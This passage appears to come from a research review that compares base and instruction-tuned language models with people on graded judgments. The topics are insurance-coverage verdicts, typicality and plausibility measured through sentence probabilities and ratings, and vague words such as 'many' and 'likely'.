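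A "yes" from a base model is not always a verdict either. Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 replies that the base Llama-70B gave to the nine phrasings, and in 1,217 of them the first token matched the verdict a reader would take from the text. Among the exceptions, one reply opens with "yes or no?" and then describes a baker's claim for a lost van key, and another opens with "yes or no" but concludes "no". In both, the opening "yes" counts toward "covered", although the model was only repeating the end of the question. Such replies were rare, but this repetition could still account for a little of the probability of "yes" on every scenario, which would make the answers more alike across scenarios.

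Six of the 15 models also gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. Three are base models (Llama-3B, Llama-1B and GPT-2-medium) and three are tuned (Llama-8B, Llama-1B and gemma-7b), so tuning does not reliably cause or remove the problem. After tuning, the number of "covered" verdicts fell from 127 to 53 for Llama-3B but rose from 39 to 131 for gemma-7b.

Identical verdicts can have different probabilities. If those differences reflect graded judgments, the probability of "covered" should rise with the share of people who say "covered".

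### Agreement with people's application rates

To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts people's application rate from Δ. R² is the share of the variation in that rate that the line accounts for. Using the yes-probability instead of Δ changed R² by at most about 0.02. For each model, the paper reports the result from whichever of the nine phrasings gave the highest R².

The slope of the line, m, equals the correlation r multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so |r| / (2|m|) gives the spread of a model's answers relative to people's. The 2 adjusts for the scale of Δ, which is twice as long as that of the application rate. A value of 1 means that the model's answers vary as widely as people's rates do.

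| Model | R², base | R², tuned | Relative spread, base | Relative spread, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-8B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| gemma-7b | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | no base model tested | 0.60 | no base model tested | 1.5 |

Neither version of Llama-1B correlated significantly with human judgments, so the table omits it. The base Llama-3B's correlation was statistically significant but negative, so the more it favoured "covered", the fewer people agreed.

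The highest R² for a base model is 0.25, a correlation of about 0.5, and the others are at 0.10 or below. Most of these base models therefore showed very little gradation that tuning could remove. Their answers also varied only about a tenth as widely as people's. Tuning widened the spread in all five pairs, but in no pair did it clearly exceed people's. GPT-4's spread does exceed people's, at 1.5, but without its base model we can't tell how much of that came from post-training.

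Comparing each model at its own best phrasing still supports a firm conclusion about tuning, even though the best phrasing often differs between a base model and its tuned version. The tuned Llama-70B reached an R² of 0.523 on the plain question. Its base version reached at most 0.25 on any phrasing, so tuning at least doubled R² on the plain question. By the same reasoning, R² rose in Llama-8B, Llama-3B and OLMo-2-7B on the phrasing that suited the tuned model best. It fell in gemma-7b on the plain question, from 0.10 to 0.06 or less. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) conclude that tuning "slightly improves" calibration to human judgments. That describes most of the pairs fairly but understates the gain in Llama-70B.

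Even the better models do not fully match human judgments. The researchers used each model's fitted line to predict the majority's verdict, which corrects for a model's overall bias toward one answer. These predictions were right on 79% of scenarios for the tuned Llama-70B and 83% for GPT-4, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". Both models are biased toward "not covered". When Llama-70B's line predicts an even split among people, the model's Δ is −0.28, equivalent to a yes-probability of 0.36 if no probability goes to other tokens.

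Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error rate of one claim in six is too high for a tool that judges might rely on. They also discuss a more favourable study by Martínez, which found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of items from decided American cases, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez compares these rates with how often judges, lawyers and laypeople disagree. The two sets of results are compatible, but agreement with the majority is a poor test of graded judgment, because a model that turned every 55% majority into a probability of 1 would still get a perfect score.

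The human study by Waldon and colleagues comes closer to testing for that kind of exaggeration. They found that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, predicted more consensus than people showed on these scenarios. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the excess, which suggests that the model could still produce at least some of the gradation. However, they did not compare InstructGPT with its base model, so the excess could have been there before RLHF.

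### The effect of phrasing

All the ranges above come from one phrasing. The other eight phrasings reverse the answer order ("no or yes"), ask whether the policyholder is *not* covered, ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a positive or negative statement, or offer two lettered options in either order. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one phrasing produced "covered" and at least one produced "not covered".

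The base Llama-70B answered "covered" between 4% and 83% of the time depending on the phrasing, and the tuned version between 1% and 93%. Part of this variation comes from answering habits like those Huang and colleagues found in moral judgments. A model that ignored the claim, always said "yes" and always picked option A would answer "covered" on exactly five of the nine phrasings, because "yes" means "not covered" in three and A means "not covered" in one. The tuned Llama-1B answered "covered" on five of the nine phrasings in 129 of the 138 scenarios.

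Whether tuning makes a model more consistent depends on which phrasings we count. Four phrasings, most of which involve negation or disagreement, account for 67% of the verdicts that differed from the same model's majority verdict. The paper therefore gives results with and without them.

| Model pair | Same verdict on at least 7 of 9 phrasings, base | Same, tuned | Same verdict on all 5 steadier phrasings, base | Same, tuned |
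|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 37 | 80 | 95 | 21 |
| Llama-8B | 46 | 93 | 62 | 27 |
| Llama-3B | 3 | 15 | 14 | 33 |
| Llama-1B | 69 | 0 | 109 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 | 30 | 41 | 25 |
| gemma-7b | 36 | 98 | 43 | 82 |

Over all nine phrasings, consistency rose with instruction tuning in five of the six model pairs. Over the five steadier phrasings, it fell in four pairs, including Llama-70B, even though that pair's agreement with people improved the most. Some of the base models' consistency probably came from repeating the same answer. The base Llama-70B answered "not covered" to 110 scenarios on the plain question, and a model that strongly favors one answer will agree with itself more often than one that responds to the details of each claim.

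After tuning, rephrasing the question also changed the models' probabilities more. The researchers measured the distance between each model's answers to the plain question and to the other phrasings, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The largest distance grew in all six pairs, from 0.09 to 0.34 in Llama-70B and from 0.08 to 0.78 in gemma-7b. Some of this increase comes with the tuned models' wider range of probabilities, because the base models' narrow range left less room for change. Correlation with people also depends strongly on wording. GPT-4's R² falls from 0.60 on the plain question to 0.07 on its worst phrasing.

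In a later study with Petersen and Schneider, Purushothama tested GPT-5 on related materials with newly collected human judgments. With its reasoning mode on, the model was fairly robust to changes in phrasing, but its judgments still did not agree well with people's, so stable judgments evidently need not be graded the way human judgments are.

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tests more phrasings of fewer cases. He took five contract scenarios from work by Hoffman and Arbel, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and compared the relative probability of the two possible answers across the paraphrases. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found considerable sensitivity across models, training methods and ways of processing the output, so changing the training method does not by itself make judgments stable. However, some of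 the paraphrases altered the wording substantially, so part of the variation may be a reasonable response to a different question. Five scenarios are also too few to show how post-training changes judgments across the range from clear to borderline cases.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports how widely the answers spread rather than how often the verdict flips, which is what matters in court. The distinction also matters for sharpening, which can make a tuned model look much less stable than its base model when measured by spread, even if its verdicts are just as stable. Suppose a base model gives two paraphrases yes-probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65. A sharpening slope of 4 changes these to 0.69 and 0.92, which more than doubles the gap but leaves both verdicts at "yes".

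### Sharpening, shift or collapse

Sharpening alone cannot explain the results, because it never moves yes-probabilities across 0.5, and verdicts changed in five of the six pairs. At least 80 claims changed sides in Llama-8B, at least 92 in gemma-7b, and at least 17 in OLMo-2-7B, where the number of "covered" verdicts changed least. These changes look like shifts whose direction depends on the model. Tuning moved the verdicts toward "covered" in Llama-70B and gemma-7b and toward "not covered" in Llama-8B, Llama-3B and OLMo-2-7B. The paper describes "covered" as predominant in the tuned Llama-70B, but the model gave that verdict on only 59 of 138 claims.

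Sharpening combined with a shift would fit the wider ranges and the changed verdicts, but neither changes the order of the claims, and in Llama-70B the order probably changed too. Because R² measures fit to a straight line, it can rise when a scale is stretched unevenly, even if the order stays the same. But an increase from at most 0.25 to 0.52 seems large for that alone. More likely, the tuned model ranks the claims in an order closer to people's. If so, post-training either added usable gradation to this model or made it better at expressing gradation it already had.

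A shift in answers and a loss of variety also occur separately on legal questions outside insurance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were generally in line with people's but more alike. On 19 questions they were also significantly higher or lower than people's, though only four of these differences were extreme. On one question about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. Comparing models with people does not show how much of either difference post-training caused.

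Collapse is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires comparing the base and tuned models' answers to each claim, and the published tables give only totals. Gemma-7b is the best candidate. Its tuned version answered "covered" 131 times, used the whole range from 0 to 1, and matched people's judgments slightly less closely than the base version did. But the base version hardly matched them either, so any ordering of claims that tuning destroyed was mostly not the one people gave. The tuned Llama-70B shows why uniform verdicts are weak evidence of collapse. When asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, it gave nearly all "not covered" verdicts, yet its probabilities still had an R² of 0.26 with people's application rates, about as high as its base version reached on any phrasing. Moving the cutoff would recover some of the distinctions lost in the verdicts.

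## Typicality and plausibility in sentence probabilities and ratings

Sentence probabilities are fairer to base models than the direct questions researchers used in the insurance study, because measuring them doesn't require asking the model a question. Researchers have used these probabilities to test whether models order category members by typicality and events by plausibility, and one study uses them to compare three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. With aligned models, researchers more often ask for a numerical rating. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict, since tuning left sentence probabilities about as accurate as before or slightly less accurate, yet GPT-4's ratings closely follow people's.

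### Early models and Rosch's typicality ratings

Misra and colleagues tested GPT, GPT-2, BERT and several similar models released between 2018 and 2020. None had any post-training, so the results serve only as a baseline for studying the effects of tuning. For each of Rosch's 565 items, they measured the probability of the category name after a phrase such as "A robin is a", then computed the rank correlation with people's typicality ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 depending on the model, and was generally higher for larger models. They also built a simpler program that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of word sequences in Wikipedia. This program had the lowest correlation, but some of the smaller neural models barely beat it, so part of the match with human ratings may come from how often certain phrases occur in print.

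The second test used made-up facts. It scored how probable the models rated "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". The models tended to repeat "can dax" whatever category came before it, and the words of the first sentence affected the scores even when the researchers shuffled them. Together these two effects explained 43% of the variation in the scores. After the researchers subtracted them, the scores correlated with typicality at 0.27 to 0.45, and model size made almost no difference.

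Misra and colleagues also split each category into a more typical and a less typical half. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, they found that the averages of the two halves were closer together for every model than for people. A weak correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings would produce this result by itself. If a model orders the items differently from people, each half contains a mixture of its high and low scores, and the two averages end up close together even when the individual scores are far apart. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that untuned models apply categories in a flatter way than people do.

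### Plausible and implausible events before and after tuning

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of each of three open 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The paper describes the tuned versions only as instruction-tuned, so we can't use it to determine the effect of RLHF.

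The test concerns the plausibility of events, which, like typicality, comes in degrees. Each item pairs a plausible sentence with a less plausible one, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.50. In one set, swapping the nouns makes the event impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop", "The laptop bought the teacher"). In another, the swap only makes it unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy", "The boy tutored the nanny"). The sentences in these pairs contain the same words, so the frequency of individual words can't favour either one. The last set changes the object ("The actor won the award", "The actor won the battle"), so word frequency could affect the comparison. The first two sets have 391 items in total, and the last has 395. People rated all the sentences from 1 to 7, and in the table they get a pair right if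 the plausible sentence has the higher average rating.

| Sentence pairs | People | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Falcon, base | Falcon, tuned | MPT, base | MPT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap makes the event impossible | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Swap makes the event unlikely | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Different object | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

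Only three of the nine differences between base and tuned versions are statistically significant. Mistral lost 9 points on the unlikely swaps, Falcon lost 3 on the impossible ones, and Mistral gained 2 on the pairs with different objects. The evidence is stronger for Mistral's 9-point loss than for the other two, which pass only the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine comparisons, one could easily pass that threshold by chance. MPT's accuracy was the same to two decimal places before and after tuning in every set.

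Mistral and Falcon both lost the most on the unlikely swaps, where the two events differ only in degree. This loss seems to come from how tuned models respond to the wording, rather than from tuning blurring fine distinctions before coarse ones. Kauf and colleagues also wrote each of the swapped pairs in the passive voice. In a statistical model of all three families, the base versions' advantage was 0.36 for active sentences, but a correction of −0.37 for passive ones removed almost all of it. "The boy was tutored by the nanny" describes the same event as "The nanny tutored the boy", so a model that had lost the information about which event is more likely should do worse on both.

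Kauf and colleagues found no general improvement from tuning, though there was a reason to expect one. People write about surprising events more often than ordinary ones, so a base model may overestimate how common the surprising ones are. Training on answers that people want could correct this bias.

### What accuracy on pairs can miss

Accuracy on pairs depends only on which sentence in each pair is more probable. Suppose a base model gives a plausible sentence a log-probability of −20 and an implausible one −24, so that the first is about 55 times as probable. If tuning doubled both values to −40 and −48, the first would be about 3,000 times as probable, but the model would still get the pair right. Tuning could therefore have sharpened MPT's probabilities a great deal even though its accuracy did not change. A model could even score 1.00 with no gradation at all, by giving every plausible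 sentence one value and every implausible sentence a lower one.

Sharpening or a shift, by contrast, can't explain Mistral's loss, because neither would reverse the order of a pair. At least 9% of the unlikely swaps must have gone from right to wrong. Judging by sentence probabilities, the tuned model partly lost the base model's ordering of these sentences.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to graded judgment. It used 100 items from an earlier study in which people decided whether a sentence made sense, sometimes after reading a sentence of context. For example, "The girl had a little beak" makes little sense unless we know she dressed up as a canary for Halloween. The share of people who accept a sentence is an application rate for "makes sense". Each item had an ordinary version, an odd version, and an odd version explained by the context. Kauf and colleagues scored how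 closely each model's pattern of responses across the three versions matched people's, with 1 meaning an identical pattern.

| Model pair | Probability of the key word, base | Same, tuned | Yes-or-no answer, base | Same, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Falcon | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| MPT | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Tuning barely changed how well the models matched people when the researchers measured the probability of the key word, such as "beak". It improved the match in all three pairs when the models answered a yes-or-no question, but those answers still matched people less well than the probabilities did. The paper defines this measure as running from 0 to 1 but reports an unexplained value of −0.05, so small differences deserve little weight. The researchers also rescaled each model's responses to a common range before comparing them,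 which would hide uniform sharpening here too.

Most of the base models often favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. The tuned models matched people's pattern of answers more closely, but they accepted explained sentences less often than people did and odd ones more often, so their average acceptance rates were less extreme. This doesn't show that their judgments were more graded, because each reply was "yes" or "no", and wrong replies pull an average toward the middle.

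### The same sentences read in five ways

Kauf and colleagues also used four prompts to ask the models directly which sentences were plausible. These are Mistral's results on the unlikely swaps, with its sentence probabilities for comparison.

| How the researchers read the judgment | Base | Tuned | Score from guessing, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
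| Choice between two numbered sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, with credit only if both sentences are right | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Tuning made sentence probability a worse measure of which event is more likely, but it improved results on three of the four prompts. On the numbered choice, the tuned model did about as well as the base model's sentence probabilities. The tuned model evidently still contained the information about which event is more likely, even though its sentence probabilities reflected it less well.

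The base model's score of 0.14 in the last row is below chance because a model that always answers "yes" gets the implausible sentence wrong in every pair and scores zero. Much of the rise to 0.46 may therefore come from a weaker tendency to repeat one answer. For the ratings, a model that picked at random would score 0.43, not 0.50, because pairs with tied ratings get no credit. The base model's ratings scored barely above 0.43.

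Only Mistral showed these gains. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance on all four prompts even after tuning, although their sentence probabilities were nearly as accurate as Mistral's. Instruction tuning can make a model's knowledge easier to elicit with a question, but it did not do so for plausibility in two of these three pairs.

### GPT-4's ratings of books and tweets

In *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) asked an aligned model directly for typicality ratings. GPT-4 rated how typical a book was of the mystery genre, from 0 to 100, based on a short description. The set had 1,000 descriptions, half of them of mystery books, and a second set for romance had the same structure. GPT-4 also rated how typical 900 tweets by members of the US Congress were of the Democratic Party and of the Republican Party. The tweets were posted in 2023, after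 GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them.

About ten people rated each book and about 15 rated each tweet, and the researchers averaged their ratings. According to the working paper, they used a single numerical reply from GPT-4 for each item and repeated the query only when the reply contained no number. The two sets of ratings therefore differ in noise, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people, while a single reply keeps whatever randomness the model has. A human average near 50 can also hide a split among raters, as an application rate can.

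| Concept | Correlation, all items | Correlation, items in the category | Correlation, items outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Romance | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Democratic Party | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Republican Party | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Clear cases inflate the correlations over all items, so the last two columns are a better test of gradation. A model that only sorted items into members and nonmembers would score near zero in those columns, and GPT-4 clearly did more than that. It matched people least closely on each party's own tweets.

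GPT-4 could still have exaggerated the differences, because correlation does not measure the slope. The study therefore shows that an aligned model can keep much of people's ordering, but not that its ratings are as moderate as people's. Le Mens and colleagues did not test GPT-4's base version, so we can't tell whether post-training improved or damaged the ordering.

Their results for older models show how hard such a comparison would be. The original GPT-3 models did not reply with numbers, so the researchers could not use them. Another GPT-3 model, text-curie-001, did give numbers, but more than 90% of its ratings of tweets were exactly 50. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.13 for the Democratic Party and 0.01 for the Republican Party. Yet it would rank as the most graded model in the study if gradedness were measured only by the share of answers in the middle range.

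The working paper also reports that the same group had earlier trained a BERT-based classifier on 680,000 book descriptions labelled only by genre, with no indication of degree. The logarithm of its probability for a genre still correlated with people's typicality ratings at 0.87 for mystery and 0.86 for romance, and at 0.54 to 0.72 within members and nonmembers taken separately. A model trained on all-or-nothing labels can therefore still make graded judgments, provided that similar descriptions sometimes carry different labels.

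How well an aligned model's typicality judgments match people's also depends on the language. In a 2025 comparison on eight categories in English, French, Portuguese, German and Spanish, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched human norms closely in English and French, but not in all five languages. The amount of French in the training data does not by itself explain the close match in French. Human typicality gradients also differed between the languages, so a model should not simply apply its English ordering to the others.

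### Italian subcategories and word vectors

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences to get some information about degrees of typicality. They asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses, and scored each answer by how readily people produced it. For each thing, they compared two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the most readily named kind and one with the least. A model was right if the sentence with the most readily named kind was more predictable to it.

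If models track degrees, they should do better when people's scores for the two kinds in a pair are far apart. All eight models did, averaging about 61% accuracy on pairs with distant scores and 47% on pairs with close ones. Guessing gives 50%. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, went from 59% on close pairs to 70% on distant ones. Each group contained fewer than 80 pairs, so the difference for any single model could be chance, but the agreement among all eight is more persuasive. The scores measure how easily a kind comes to mind, which is related to typicality but is not a rating of it. Common phrases are also easier for people to produce and for models to predict, so frequency could explain some of the effect.

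The same models gave quite different results when Pedrotti and colleagues had them name the kinds themselves. Nemo-12B did best, with 24% of its top five answers matching people's top five, but it did worse than Llama-3.1-70B on the sentence pairs at every level of difficulty. Which model is closer to people therefore depends on the task. The researchers tested one version of each model, so their results do not show whether tuning helped or hurt.

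*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words inside more than 40 models, rather than the models' answers. It used 1,049 items from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Grouping similar vectors recovered people's categories fairly well, with the models averaging about 0.55 at their best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

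To test for typicality, the researchers measured how similar each item's vector was to that of its category name. A typical bird like "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For Llama 3.1 70B, this similarity correlated with people's typicality ratings at only 0.12 to 0.16, depending on the dataset. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The captions of the paper's tables describe a human scale on which higher scores mean less typical, so a positive correlation would mean that the model and people disagreed. But the paper's text presents these correlations as agreement, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale first.

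The measurement is too narrow to support the conclusion by Shani and colleagues that language models compress categories and lose the finer distinctions within them. These vectors come from the model's input layer, before it has processed any context, but a model rating a penguin's typicality can also use what its later layers compute. They also tested the layers that grouped items best, where the match with typicality was generally even weaker, but closeness to the category name is only one way a layer could represent typicality. The typicality tables don't include base and tuned versions of the same model, so the weak correlations are not evidence that post-training removed anything.

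### Why the results do not conflict

Tuning damaged models' sentence probabilities, which seemed to conflict with GPT-4's good ratings. But tuning made Mistral's sentence probabilities less accurate and its numbered choices more accurate on the same sentences, so one model can show both patterns.

A likely reason is that the two measures depend on different skills. The probability of "The nanny tutored the boy" measures how likely the model is to write that sentence with no preceding text. Instruction tuning teaches a model to reply to requests, which may change the probabilities of isolated sentences for reasons unrelated to their plausibility. It also teaches the model to follow instructions such as "respond with either 1 or 2", which the base version does poorly. Kauf and colleagues cite two earlier findings that fit this explanation. Tuning made raw probabilities less useful as measures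 of a model's confidence, and it made them worse at predicting how long people take to read.

The difference between Misra and colleagues' 0.41 and GPT-4's 0.90 may not come entirely from the change in reading. GPT-4 is a far more capable model, and it judged whole book descriptions, which contain much more information than a single word like "robin". These results also don't show that GPT-4's sentence probabilities would be poor. A loss in one reading doesn't always come with a gain in another, as Falcon's results show.

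None of these studies tested a base model and its tuned version on whether the same borderline items belong to a category. The insurance comparison is closer to that test, although its question was about coverage. A direct test could use the classic items that Shani and colleagues have published in machine-readable form, which include McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on membership and typicality. Researchers could measure yes-probabilities and sentence probabilities for bookends, chairs and cucumbers in a matched pair of models. The slope of the yes-probabilities would distinguish sharpening from a shift, and the sentence probabilities would show whether the models retain any order missing from their answers.

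## Vague quantity words: "few", "many" and "likely"

Quantity words allow a finer test of graded judgment than categories like fruit or furniture, because researchers can vary the number of objects in a picture and see where "many" starts to apply. They can also ask which number a word like "likely" or "slightly" stands for. None of the studies of these words compares a base model with the model tuned from it, so they mainly show how tuned models differ from people. Some models exaggerate when they rate statements about pictures. When models turn words into numbers, their answers for any one word tend to vary less than people's, and one model gives several words the same number.

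### How people judged the pictures

For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 native English speakers. Each of the 1,089 images showed between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, such as apples or birds, with the counts spread evenly over that range. Each person saw 100 images, each with a statement such as "There are many apples in the image", and rated the statement's accuracy on a slider from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate". The statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word.

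People's average ratings followed smooth curves. As the number of objects grew, ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose almost identically, ratings for "few" and "a few" fell, and ratings for "some" fell less steeply. The statement with no quantity word got high ratings at nearly every number. The share of the image the objects filled and their usual size in real life also affected the ratings, but less than their number did.

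Individual people seem to have made graded judgments about the quantity words. Sharp cutoffs that differed from person to person could also produce a smooth average, but then ratings would gather at the end of the slider, and they did so only for the statement with no quantity word. Each combination of image and statement received only about three ratings, so the average for a single image is noisy, which limits how well any model could correlate with people.

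### Sentence probabilities and multiple choice

Wong and colleagues ran three tests on five vision-language models, which connect a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. In the first test, they asked "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" and measured the log-probability of each of the six statements as a reply, corrected for length. In the third, a multiple-choice test, they listed the statements as lettered options and measured the log-probability of each letter. The table gives correlations with people's ratings. BLIP-2 is the only model that is not instruction-tuned, and the paper gives no multiple-choice result for it.

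| Model | "Few", statement | "Some", statement | "Many", statement | "Few", multiple choice | "Many", multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.14 | not reported | not reported |
| InstructBLIP | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Molmo | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

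The two LLaVA models matched people best, but only when the question was about amounts. When the question was "How would you describe the image?", both models' probabilities followed the same pattern for every quantity word.

BLIP-2's probabilities tended to rise with the number of objects whichever quantity word the statement used. This alone would give a positive correlation for "many" and a negative one for "few", so the model's correlation of 0.14 for "many" is less impressive than it looks. Molmo also failed to distinguish between the words in the first test, but its correlation for "many" rose from −0.17 to 0.28 when it chose between lettered options. It evidently had some relevant information that its statement probabilities did not reflect.

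### Ratings at the ends of the scale

The second test was the closest to the task people did. The researchers asked the models to rate each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the main version of the prompt listed every multiple of 5 as a possible answer. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP generally failed to reply with a number. The other three models did, but the vast majority of their ratings were at the extremes of the scale. Wong and colleagues conclude that, for these models, "appropriateness is not gradable".

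This is true of the individual ratings, but the averages were still somewhat graded. The average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, because the models accepted these words more often when there were more. The models rarely accepted "few" and accepted "some" at any number. Wong and colleagues suggest that the models may have read "There are some apples" as meaning only that there are apples.

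A written rating also doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. For example, in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of emotions in faces, one model left elation out of its written list for an image. Its probability of answering "yes" for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than on 84% of the 2,500 images.

Wong and colleagues connect the mismatch between their first two tests to post-training. They point out that written ratings depend on abilities acquired in post-training, and that other researchers have found that post-training can harm calibration. But the same tuned LLaVA models produced both the extreme ratings and statement probabilities that followed people's ratings moderately well, so comparing the two can't show what training changed. Tuning also doesn't always prevent a model from rating by degree, since GPT-4's typicality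 ratings kept much of people's ordering even within a category.

### Whether instruction tuning improved the match

The paper also states that instruction-tuned models "generally align better" with people. This claim is based on comparing four tuned models with one untuned model, BLIP-2, and two of the four had lower correlations than BLIP-2 for "many" in the first test. Most of the support comes from the two LLaVA models, but they are also newer than BLIP-2 and use different language models, Mistral and Qwen2.

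BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP come closest to a before-and-after pair. The version of BLIP-2 in the study uses the language model OPT-6.7B, which *BLIP-2* (2023) describes as "unsupervised-trained", so it is close to a base model. InstructBLIP uses Vicuna-13B, which is about twice the size and comes from a different family. According to *InstructBLIP* (2023), Vicuna was instruction-tuned before the developers connected it to images. They then trained only the Q-Former, the component that passes information from the image encoder to the language model, and left Vicuna unchanged.

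The correlation for "many" is 0.14 in BLIP-2 and −0.01 in InstructBLIP. The difference could come from the choice of language model, its size, its earlier tuning or the later training of the Q-Former, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. InstructBLIP's developers first built a version of BLIP-2 around Vicuna. Comparing that version with InstructBLIP would isolate the effect of the Q-Former's training, but wouldn't show what instruction tuning did to the language model.

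### A narrower range for "many"

*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) tested 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, and five models on pictures of black squares and white circles. For each picture, the person or model chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" (or the equivalents in the other languages) to describe the squares, then estimated the percentage of objects that were squares. None of the models was a base model; three were "instruct" models, and two were "thinking" models, which had further reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning.

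The instruct models used "many" more narrowly than people. The middle half of their uses covered 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for people. They may apply the word in a more all-or-nothing way, but they also tended to underestimate the share of squares when it was above half, which could narrow the range by itself. The models' answers were also likely to vary less because the study compared 40 different people with 40 runs of each model, at a temperature of 0 where this could be set.

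Other words did not become narrower and more precise. GPT-4o used "most" for nearly every proportion of squares, and half of those uses were for proportions between 40% and 70%, although "most" should mean more than half. The thinking models ordered the words more like people do, but they typically used "most" for 51% to 70%, while people most often used it for 91% to 100%.

In the text-only study *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that many kinds of language model matched people better on exact expressions such as "more than half" than on vague ones such as "many". The poorer match on vague words could mean that the models draw too sharp a line, or that they draw it in a different place than people do.

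### Numbers for "likely" and "possible"

When language models interpret probability words, they differ from people most clearly in giving less varied answers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought it was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. They asked ten models the same questions, which covered 14 expressions. Most models gave higher numbers to expressions that people also rated higher, but their answers for each expression were much more concentrated than people's.

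The paper's main score gives each answer the percentage of people who gave the same number. Individual people averaged 17.6%, and always giving the most popular number would score 27.6%. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people, with Gemini reaching 25.4%. But a model that reproduced people's whole spread of answers would score only about 17.6%, so a much higher score means that the model favours the popular answers and leaves out the others. This is partly because the researchers took each model's most probable answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 restored some variety in most models, but not in GPT-4.

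The models' own beliefs also affected their answers. For sentences about general knowledge, the six best-scoring models gave numbers averaging 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. A model's number for a graded word can therefore partly reflect its own confidence in a fact, even when the question is about what somebody else believes.

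Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 probability words. When the prompt was about a man or a woman, some GPT models gave the same number every time for expressions such as "highly likely", though the researchers collected only about ten answers for each.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability expressions. Each model gave each expression a number from 0 to 100, ten times. The study compared the averages with norms that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

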